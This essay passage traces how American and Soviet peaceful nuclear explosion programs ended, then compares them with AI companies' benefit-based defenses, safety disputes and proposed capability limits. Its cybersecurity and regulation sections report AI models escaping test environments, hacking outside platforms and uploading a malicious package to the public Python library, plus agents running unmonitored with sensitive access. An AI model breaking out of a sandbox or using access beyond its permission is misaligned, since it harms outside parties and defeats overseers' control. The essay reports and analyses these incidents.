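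The next planned experiment was Wagon Wheel, in Sublette County, Wyoming. Five 100-kt explosives would have gone off one after another in a single well, which Livermore thought would produce gas much more cheaply than firing several at once. The Wyoming history article *plowshares program* gives several reasons why the plan stalled, including politics in Washington and new information about the dangers, but puts most weight on intense local opposition. By early 1974 the AEC had not decided whether to request funding for it.

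Plowshare then faded out over several years. Engineers finished testing the Rio Blanco well in December 1974, and the AEC's successor quickly wound down the remaining studies. Active work probably ended in fiscal year 1975, and the program formally ended in 1977. The official *Summary of U.S. PNE experience* describes nuclear gas production as technically feasible but still economically uncertain. Nobody had tried firing the explosives in sequence, the method AEC officials had expected to be the most economical.

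## What treaties did, and why the Soviet program stopped later

No treaty in force at the time banned contained explosions like the last American and Soviet PNEs. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the first agreement to forbid all peaceful explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It can't have ended either program, because the last American PNE took place 23 years earlier and the last Soviet one eight years earlier. Earlier agreements could still have weakened the programs, as could the hope of a complete ban, which governments pursued on and off throughout the period.

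### The debris clause

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows an underground explosion unless it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" that controls the site. Read literally, this rules out almost any cratering explosion, because some of the radioactive atoms it puts into the air will drift abroad.

According to Nordyke, the AEC read the clause loosely, as forbidding only debris that reached another country in amounts "sufficient to establish that such contamination resulted from a recent test". Under that reading, a cloud could legally cross the border if it was too thin for anyone to identify, and the AEC carried out all its later cratering shots on this basis. The limit therefore depended on how sensitive other countries' instruments were, not on the risk to health, and better air filters in Canada would have reduced the amount the AEC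 could release in Nevada.

The Russian text is looser in a different way, because it uses "radioactive fallout" where the English uses "radioactive debris". The two texts are equally authentic. Gas that drifts over a border without settling isn't fallout, so the Russian wording seems to permit it. When the United States complained about Chagan, the Soviet government ruled out any "fallout" beyond Soviet territory, which, at least in translation, matches the wording of the Russian text rather than the English.

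Neither reading of the clause allowed a Central American canal. Digging one would have taken hundreds of cratering explosions in a narrow country with an ocean on each side, and debris over the open ocean is also outside a country's territorial limits. Palanquin, at only 4.3 kt, had sent a cloud most of the way to Canada, which is about 1,300 km north of the test site. The clause hardly affected gas wells, storage cavities or seismic surveys, because a small leak from a contained explosion will usually thin out before it reaches a border.

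During the Senate's hearings on the treaty, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg testified that the United States could not dig a canal across a small country with nuclear explosives without renegotiating the treaty. Any amendment needed the approval of all three original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so the Soviet Union could veto a nuclear-dug canal in Panama. Congress still funded the canal study the following year.

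The treaty therefore hindered Plowshare's biggest plan more than its experiments. The AEC fired five of its six cratering shots after 1963, and the gas experiments went ahead without treaty problems.

### Article V

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, supported peaceful nuclear explosions. Some of the countries that had to give up nuclear explosives worried that they would miss an important technology. Article V promised them the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" without discrimination. The price of the explosives was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

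Nordyke writes that the United States suggested the article and the Soviet Union readily agreed, in the hope of winning over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil. Gilinsky puts more weight on the countries that demanded it. Both can be right, since the United States could have suggested the article in response to those demands. The concession failed to win over India, which never joined the treaty, or Argentina and Brazil, which stayed out until the 1990s.

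Before 1968, two governments hoped to make peaceful nuclear explosions useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then gave every country that joined it a legal claim to a share of the benefits, even though the technology had not yet produced a working canal or a commercial gas field. The IAEA opened an office to coordinate requests. India had not joined, so it had no rights under Article V, but it could point out that the nuclear powers had endorsed peaceful explosions in a treaty.

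In practice, the promise required very little of the nuclear powers. The United States studied several projects with other countries, but nobody ever carried out an explosion under Article V. Gilinsky quotes Burr's judgment that the article has been "virtually a dead letter", although no one has formally removed it. Such an entitlement could have made a complete ban harder to agree on, because a ban would take away something members had been promised. But when countries negotiated a ban in the 1990s, some of those with the entitlement did not want it.

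### The Kama-Pechora canal

The Soviet Union planned the Kama-Pechora canal to refill the Caspian Sea with water from the north. The sea's level had been falling for 35 years, partly because of the climate and partly because farms and cities took water from the rivers that feed it. PNE scientists estimated that digging the central 65 km with nuclear explosives would cut the canal's cost to between a third and a half of the usual amount.

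They began with two small experiments at Semipalatinsk in the autumn of 1968. The first was a single explosion of 0.24 kt. In the second, three charges of the same size, placed 40 m apart, made a trench 142 m long and 16 m deep. The trench was narrower and shallower than they had expected from the single crater, but the result was otherwise encouraging.

The ground along the real route was much less promising. The northern 30 km of the nuclear section ran through rock, but the southern 35 km was mostly waterlogged alluvium, a loose river sediment. Engineers doubted that canal banks would hold in it. To test this, they fired the three Taiga charges at the southern end in February 1971, about 165 m apart.

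The explosion made a crater 700 m long and 340 m wide, almost 50 percent larger than planned, but only 10 to 15 m deep. The wet banks had slumped to a slope of 8 to 10 degrees. Soviet scientists stayed optimistic, but Nordyke thinks that by almost any measure the result ruled out nuclear digging on the southern part, more than half of the section they had offered to dig.

Taiga also caused a problem under the debris clause, since other countries detected its radioactivity and protested. At Taiga's spacing, 65 km of canal would have needed about 390 explosives, 130 times as many as Taiga used. Larger charges could have been placed farther apart, but even a tenth as many would have given foreign governments reason to protest for years.

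Soviet officials saw the difficulty and tried to negotiate around it, which was one of their main reasons for the technical meetings with the Americans that began in 1969. They wanted both governments to agree that a large digging project was acceptable if it met radiation safety guidelines, whether or not anyone abroad could detect it. This would have replaced a rule based on detection with one based on harm, which is easier to defend on health grounds but much harder to enforce. The two sides discussed several ideas but did not agree on any of them.

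The canal stayed in Soviet plans for years after the slumped crater. Soviet scientists presented the Taiga results in Vienna in January 1975 and said they intended to go ahead, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly cited the canal in the talks that led to the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. Then, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, academics and officials began to object to the government's huge river diversions. They worried about the climate and about what would happen to the Arctic if so much fresh water went south. By the mid-1980s the government had largely dropped the plans. (Nordyke's own summary puts the loss of official support in the early 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with what Soviet officials were saying in 1975 and 1976.)

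These critics objected to the canal itself, however it was dug, and they probably didn't stop the nuclear part of the project. Soviet engineers fired their last excavation shot of any kind in December 1974, before the opposition had grown strong. The treaty and the wet ground better explain why the shots stopped, though it's difficult to say which mattered more. To continue, the project would have needed both an understanding with Washington and a way to keep the canal's banks from collapsing.

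### How the Soviet program stopped

Every nuclear explosion the Soviet Union set off after 1974 was meant to stay underground, so the 1963 treaty was no longer an obstacle to the program. The next threat was a possible complete test ban.

Morokhov's informal proposals to allow peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) under a test ban failed, and on 2 November 1977 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on PNEs for as long as the ban lasted. Shortly afterward Andronik Petrosyants, Morokhov's superior at the atomic energy committee, replaced him as head of the delegation.

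This happened within about two weeks, while the program was still expanding and civilian ministries were sponsoring most of its explosions. It is strong evidence that the leadership valued a test ban more than the surveys and storage tanks. It also counts against the idea that Moscow kept PNEs mainly to keep testing weapons, because an exemption for them would have been more useful than ever under a complete ban. But Brezhnev's offer depended on a treaty that was never concluded. The negotiations stalled over other issues, and the Reagan administration abandoned them in 1981. Soviet engineers kept setting off explosions after the offer, including all those that created the Vega storage cavities. If the talks had succeeded, a treaty would have ended the Soviet program about a decade before it actually stopped.

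Mikhail Gorbachev then tried to bring about a ban by setting an example. He stopped weapons tests for 18 months in 1985 and 1986, and the Soviet Union fired no PNEs during the pause either. The United States did not stop its own tests, and both kinds of explosion resumed when the pause ended. The last PNE, on 6 September 1988, was a seismic survey shot in the Arkhangelsk region of northern Russia. On 19 October 1989 the government began another pause, this time unannounced, which also covered PNEs.

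The program's last explosion came more than thirteen months before the 1989 pause, which Nordyke treats as the end of the program. The program had averaged about five explosions a year, so the gap may mean that the leadership had already decided to stop, or that the sponsoring ministries were running out of money or interest. Either way, the pause more clearly prevented a restart than interrupted the program. In October 1990, after the year-long pause, the Soviet Union carried out one more weapons test but no PNE.

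Including peaceful explosions in the pause made diplomatic sense. Gorbachev wanted other governments to stop testing, and they would hardly have believed in a Soviet halt if seismographs had kept recording nuclear explosions near Soviet gas fields. The campaign for a treaty therefore ended the program seven years before a treaty was ready to sign.

Public opposition had little time to help end the program. Most people near the sites learned of the explosions only in the late 1980s, under Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, when newspapers began to list them and describe their consequences, often with alarm. Nordyke complains that the atomic energy ministry released too little hard data for a rational discussion, and that after decades of poor industrial safety the public was ready to believe the worst. By 1989 people in Kazakhstan were protesting against weapons tests at Semipalatinsk.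 Those protests may have influenced the pause that October, but they came after the last peaceful explosion. Publicity probably did more to keep the program from returning than to end it.

### China's exemption and the 1996 treaty

Negotiations on a complete test ban resumed in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva. In the General Assembly, 156 countries supported them, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report from a British disarmament group. Peaceful explosions came up at once. The United States, Britain and France wanted to ban them, although France had studied them for its own use in the early 1970s. Russia, which had far more experience with them than any other country, expressed reservations early on, according to the Acronym Institute, but accepted the ban without campaigning for it.

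China held out for a provision that would allow peaceful nuclear explosions at some future date, though it had never shown any interest in them. It was also the only nuclear power still planning to test weapons before the treaty took effect. Its motive is uncertain. It may have wanted to keep an option open, perhaps one useful to its weapons designers, or to have something to trade later for a concession.

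Some of the countries that argued against China had no nuclear weapons. Austria told the Conference on Disarmament that the ban had to cover "so-called" peaceful explosions, citing their effects on health and the environment. Austria and Canada both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they were arguing to give up a benefit that Article V had promised them.

On 6 June 1996 the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, dropped the demand and proposed that a future review conference reconsider the question. Canada welcomed most of his speech but told the Conference on Disarmament that it did not accept the concept of a peaceful nuclear explosion.

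The treaty included the review clause. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a review conference may take place every ten years, and if any member asks, it must consider whether to permit underground explosions for peaceful purposes. Under the treaty, the conference can recommend a change only by consensus, and the change must "preclude any military benefits". Negotiators had looked for a way to rule out military benefits since 1958 and had not found one, so the clause let China withdraw its demand without giving it much in return.

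Article I of the 1996 treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The 1963 treaty uses almost the same phrase, but the 1996 treaty applies it everywhere, including underground.

### Where the ban stands in late 2026

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because it takes effect only when 44 listed countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. By 24 September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Of the 44, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. (The Council also lists Indonesia as not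 having ratified, but it did so in 2012.) Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect, so the clause on peaceful explosions has never been used.

Governments have mostly behaved as if the ban were binding. North Korea is the only country to have set off a nuclear explosion this century, most recently in September 2017. In October 2025, however, President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied that there were plans for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 the United States had not conducted any.

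The dispute over testing has since intensified. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief warned in August that any new test could set off an arms race. *Захарова* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, quotes the Russian foreign ministry calling Trump's instruction a direct threat to the testing moratorium. In October the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials accuse China of a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020 and Russia of past secret tests. Both countries deny testing.

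This matters for any future exemption for peaceful explosions. Ten tons is 0.01 kt, the yield of the smallest Soviet PNEs. If governments can't agree whether an explosion of that size took place, they would have even more trouble agreeing on what it was for. Detection may improve. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognize low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). If the major powers openly returned to weapons testing, they would again have little reason to disguise a test as peaceful.

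### Two countries compared

The two programs make a rough natural experiment on the effect of public opposition. Both countries had weapons laboratories that wanted the work, both signed the same treaties, and both started with digging and oil or gas projects. But the American public knew about the explosions and could object, while the Soviet public mostly didn't know and couldn't object. The United States carried out 27 tests in about 12 years, and the Soviet Union carried out 122 in about 23 years.

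The American total includes tests to develop the explosives, but the Soviet total leaves out 40 such tests at the weapons sites. The table uses Nordyke's figures, which give the United States 28 tests instead of the official 27.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in the field or to study effects | 12 | 122 |
| of which digging | 6 | 10 |
| of which oil and gas production | 3 | 21 |
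| of which storage cavities | 0 | 25 |
| of which seismic surveys | 0 | 39 |
| Tests to develop devices and methods | 16 | 40 |

When explosions for device development are excluded to make the counts comparable, the Soviet Union carried out about ten times as many peaceful nuclear explosions as the United States, a larger lead than the usual totals suggest. Much of the difference comes from explosions for storage and seismic surveys, which the United States never tried.

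The uses that both countries tried had surprisingly similar outcomes. Neither country dug a canal, and both had stopped cratering by the end of 1974. Soviet engineers fired seven times as many shots for oil and gas production as the Americans did, with better reported results, but the method did not become an industry there either. These ideas could therefore fail even without a public free to oppose them. Slumping ground, contaminated products and the debris clause could explain much of the failure.

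The freedom to object seems to have mattered most for storage. Columbia Gas wanted a nuclear storage cavity in Pennsylvania, but people living nearby stopped the project before the first shot. The Soviet gas industry wanted similar cavities, and nobody living near Orenburg or Astrakhan was in a position to refuse. The effect of this freedom is harder to judge for seismic surveys. Lines of nuclear explosions across several American states would surely have met resistance, but seismic surveying isn't among the industrial uses that Nordyke says Plowshare studied closely, so there may have been no American customer for it.

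The two countries differed in many other ways. Soviet ministries spent planned budgets, while American companies risked their own money and could leave after a bad result. Soviet industry lacked some of the equipment that American companies could buy, which made nuclear methods more attractive. Siberia also had long stretches of nearly empty land. The Soviet program began three years later and could learn from published American results. With only two countries and so many differences, the comparison can't show how many of the extra Soviet explosions and years came from silencing the public.

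Plowshare needed the cooperation of companies, regulators, landowners and eventually Colorado's voters, and it faded as one after another withdrew or refused. The Soviet program could continue without the consent of the people who lived nearby, so only the sponsoring ministries or the national leadership could stop it. The ministries were still ordering explosions in 1987 and 1988. The leadership had been willing to give them up since 1977, but only as part of a wider halt to nuclear testing.

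## AI capabilities defended by their benefits

All three explanations for the nuclear programs have counterparts in the current argument about AI. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies at the center of the argument, say the benefits will be enormous. Some critics answer that talk of doing good hides a race for power, and others think money and competition would keep development going whatever anyone believed.

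### What the laboratories promise and what they have delivered

The benefits AI leaders promise most often are medical. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease "within the next decade or so". That September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a similar hope to argue for more computing power in a blog post called "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might let AI work out how to cure cancer or else tutor every student on earth. He concluded "let's go build", because nobody would want to choose between the two.

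Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has grown warier of such claims. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said most people think it is deceptive. He attributed this to a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and thought delivering results would do more than advertising to overcome it.

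Outsiders can most easily check the results in software and mathematics. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in work done with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs first.

An ordinary test shows only that a program behaved properly on the inputs tried, while a formal proof covers every input within stated conditions. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits language models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning. People still have to decide whether the proof is about the right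 property.

The properties proved in this project were fairly narrow. For example, the proofs for a RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or many other kinds of flaw. Anthropic compared the project with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years. But the seL4 team proved a much bigger claim, that their program did what its whole specification required, so the reduction in work is smaller than the comparison suggests. Even so, the project produced a working benefit that outsiders can use and check, which Plowshare never did.

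Mathematics offers another example. According to Anthropic, the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages in 1995 and took months to verify. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year effort to put the proof into a form that computers can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models put it into that form in 30 hours. Benefits in medicine will take longer to test, because a new drug needs years of trials in patients.

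People may not need the next, more dangerous model to get these benefits. Yablokov asked whether something else could have done the job of each Soviet explosion. For AI, the alternatives would be existing models or narrower ones built for a single science. Anthropic says that its newest models completed software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, which supports the developers' case for building newer models. But developers could make the same argument for every future model, so it doesn't help decide where to stop.

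### The charge that the benefits shelter a race

Critics commonly charge that a reputation for safety and good works protects AI companies' race to build systems that nobody may be able to control. Few say that the companies use medicine to hide weapons work, and the companies are mostly open about that work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defense partnerships.

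Anthropic faced this charge on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They write that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

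The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) criticized Anthropic in an announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to the summary in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), CAIS objects that Anthropic warns about self-improvement but pitches it to investors as a core advantage. Another objection is that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pause even if rivals did not, and it dropped those commitments. CAIS also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

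More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This wide range of signers is weaker evidence of agreement about AI than it seems, because someone who fears AI and someone who wants more of it can both dislike a company that warns about AI while selling it.

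Anthropic's policy change in February is not in dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft turned ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legal language and left out some others it wanted. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, replied in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. He also thought it was stronger in some ways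 than the bill it was based on. So Anthropic was asking for regulation, but on terms that some safety advocates found too weak.

Anthropic had set out its defense before the statement appeared. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said the company had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei answered another critic by defending what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei's examples included Anthropic holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

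On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment, which means getting models to do reliably what people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

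If Anthropic had cared only about looking safe, it would probably have found something cheaper to do than delay its next model. But the delay may have cost less than it seemed to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price jumped on the news. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, and the next one was still coming.

The deeper dispute is whether a careful company should be racing at all. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, discusses this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posting as So8res (2026). He admits he isn't sure what is right for someone who expects others to build superintelligence less safely. But he argues that anyone who sets out to build it for that reason has an even greater duty to try to change the situation.

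*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique by CA23 (2026), describes Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. But the lead may be less than a month, in which case a six-week delay would use it up.

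Unlike the promise of cures, having a more careful company among the leaders is a benefit only if there is going to be an AI race anyway. This defense can therefore justify joining a race, but not starting one or keeping it going.

### Who promotes AI and who judges its safety

Companies could also continue development without any pretense, because they have a great deal of money at stake. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing the company's securities filing, puts its revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with commitments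 that large has to keep growing, which will be hard without better models.

Anthropic also told investors about the dangers. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, its registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures and mentions "existential risks to humanity". In the statement, Anthropic also warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace the directors. That difficulty could protect a decision to slow down, though critics doubt it will. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that fundraising and competition influence the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The February policy change fits that claim better than the November delay does.

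Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps strict promises when others don't may fall behind, so it loosens them. That speeds up development, which gives every company more reason to loosen its promises again.

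The companies that promote AI are also the first judges of its safety. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's own risk report of August 2026, which has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Nearby sections cover its mistakes, including a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But, much like the AEC, it both estimated the danger and counted the benefits, and unlike the AEC, it also earns the revenue.

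Outside judges have less power. Mowshowitz notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, questioned the method behind the risk report, but METR can't stop a release. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that the approach penalized companies that let customers run and adapt models themselves, and that it was also risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The institute isn't a neutral examiner, since its founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

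The American government can stop an AI model when it wants to. In June 2026, the White House forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Stan (2026) calls a shutdown in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*. The company has since released newer versions. Also in June, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #172*, the government told CAISI, its AI testing center, to stop publishing evaluations. This makes it harder for the public to tell whether officials are stopping the right models.

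### Cybersecurity: one model with two levels of access

Repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. Anthropic handles this by selling one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*) and is available only to authorized organizations. They apply through one of two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

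Anthropic has not separated the skill of defending software from the skill of attacking it, just as engineers could not develop a peaceful explosive without learning about weapons. Instead, it controls who uses the skill and for what. An AI company has some advantages here over a nuclear inspector, because it can refuse a request, look for patterns across many requests and cut off a customer. These controls fail if someone steals the model, and Amodei gave better protection against theft as one reason for the November delay. They also can't restrain a rival that offers similar abilities without safeguards.

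Anthropic's defensive project, Glasswing, uses the company's models to find flaws in widely used software so that its maintainers can fix them. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

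That figure could make the project look worse than it is. Maintainers need time to test repairs, so any fast-growing list will contain mostly recent, unfixed flaws, and they may have fixed some that the ledger doesn't yet show. But an attacker with a similar model could still find the unfixed flaws. The defenders' head start helps only if they can repair software before such models spread, and repair now seems to be the bottleneck. More capable models might help with that too, as Claude's patches in the verification project suggest.

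Rules for customers also don't cover what happens inside the laboratory. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. These incidents happened while developers were testing the models, as they are supposed to do before release, and involved no misuse by customers.

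### Biology: design models for drugs and vaccines

Biological design models learn from known proteins or genomes and propose new ones. Scientists hope to use them to develop drugs and vaccines faster, and they defend the models on those grounds. In March 2024 a large group of protein designers published a set of commitments in which they said the benefits of current AI tools for their field "far outweigh the potential for harm". They did not extend that judgment to every future tool.

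In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein that scientists at the University of Washington had designed by computer, using methods older than today's generative models. The vaccine is good evidence that protein design is useful, but it does not show that medicine needs the most powerful new models.

Someone could also use the same ability to design something harmful. Developers can leave certain data out of a model's training, or limit who may use the model. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data for its Evo 2 genome model in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. The protein designers promised to buy only from companies that do these checks.

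Leaving data on a subject out of training is a small capability limit. It makes the model worse at that subject for everyone, including an honest vaccine researcher, but nobody has to judge a user's intentions. Screening DNA orders is a use rule that takes effect at a physical step. It gives biology a checkpoint because a design on a computer harms no one until somebody makes it. Cybersecurity lacks this checkpoint, since a program that attacks other computers is ready to use as soon as it is written. The checkpoint matters most when developers publish a model for anyone to download, because they can't recall the copies or vet later users.

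### Rules on use and proposed limits on capability

A company's rules on how its AI may be used depend on its customers as well as its good intentions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited how well the model could help with AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it withdrew the policy the next day (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Customers had a fair complaint about the secrecy, but the episode also suggests that it is hard to restrict a use many paying customers want. In November, Anthropic introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This rule addresses a similar danger without taking anything away from customers.

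The European Union's AI Act includes an exemption based on use. The law does not apply to models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", nor to most research and testing before a model goes on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

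The escapes from test environments have strained this exemption. Some lawyers argue that it exempts such testing from the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though a model that hacks a real company is operating in the real world. The exemption depends on the developer's intent rather than the model's capabilities, which determine the harm it could do. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

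A capability limit would avoid questions about intentions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement accepted that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Its signers thought people could have most of these benefits without superintelligence, but developers who promise to end disease might dispute that. The statement also did not explain how a regulator would recognize when a steadily improving general model had come too close to superintelligence.

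OpenAI's leaders tried to answer this with a proposal on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced his delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed.

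To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) before seeing it. If the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Because better prediction lowers perplexity, a limit would forbid a model from going below some value. Like the 150-kt limit on explosions, it would apply whatever the model was for.

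Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or finding flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

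Limiting the computing power used for training has a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His objections to using perplexity alone are convincing, although any such limit would bind the company he works for. They don't rule out a limit that combines several measures, including tests of specific dangerous skills. The speed limit for AI that Amodei asked Congress to set would need such a measure too.

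## How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies defend their work much as the Plowshare scientists did, but the pressures that ended the nuclear programs may affect them differently. Plowshare faced poor results, wary customers and neighbors who could refuse to allow the explosions. The Soviet program stopped when its leaders wanted a test ban more than the explosions. Some of these pressures are weak for AI, and others would work only if governments built the means to apply them.

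### Money

Nuclear gas never earned anything, while Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. By 1974, the government and the gas companies had spent about three days' worth of that revenue on nuclear gas, adjusted for inflation.

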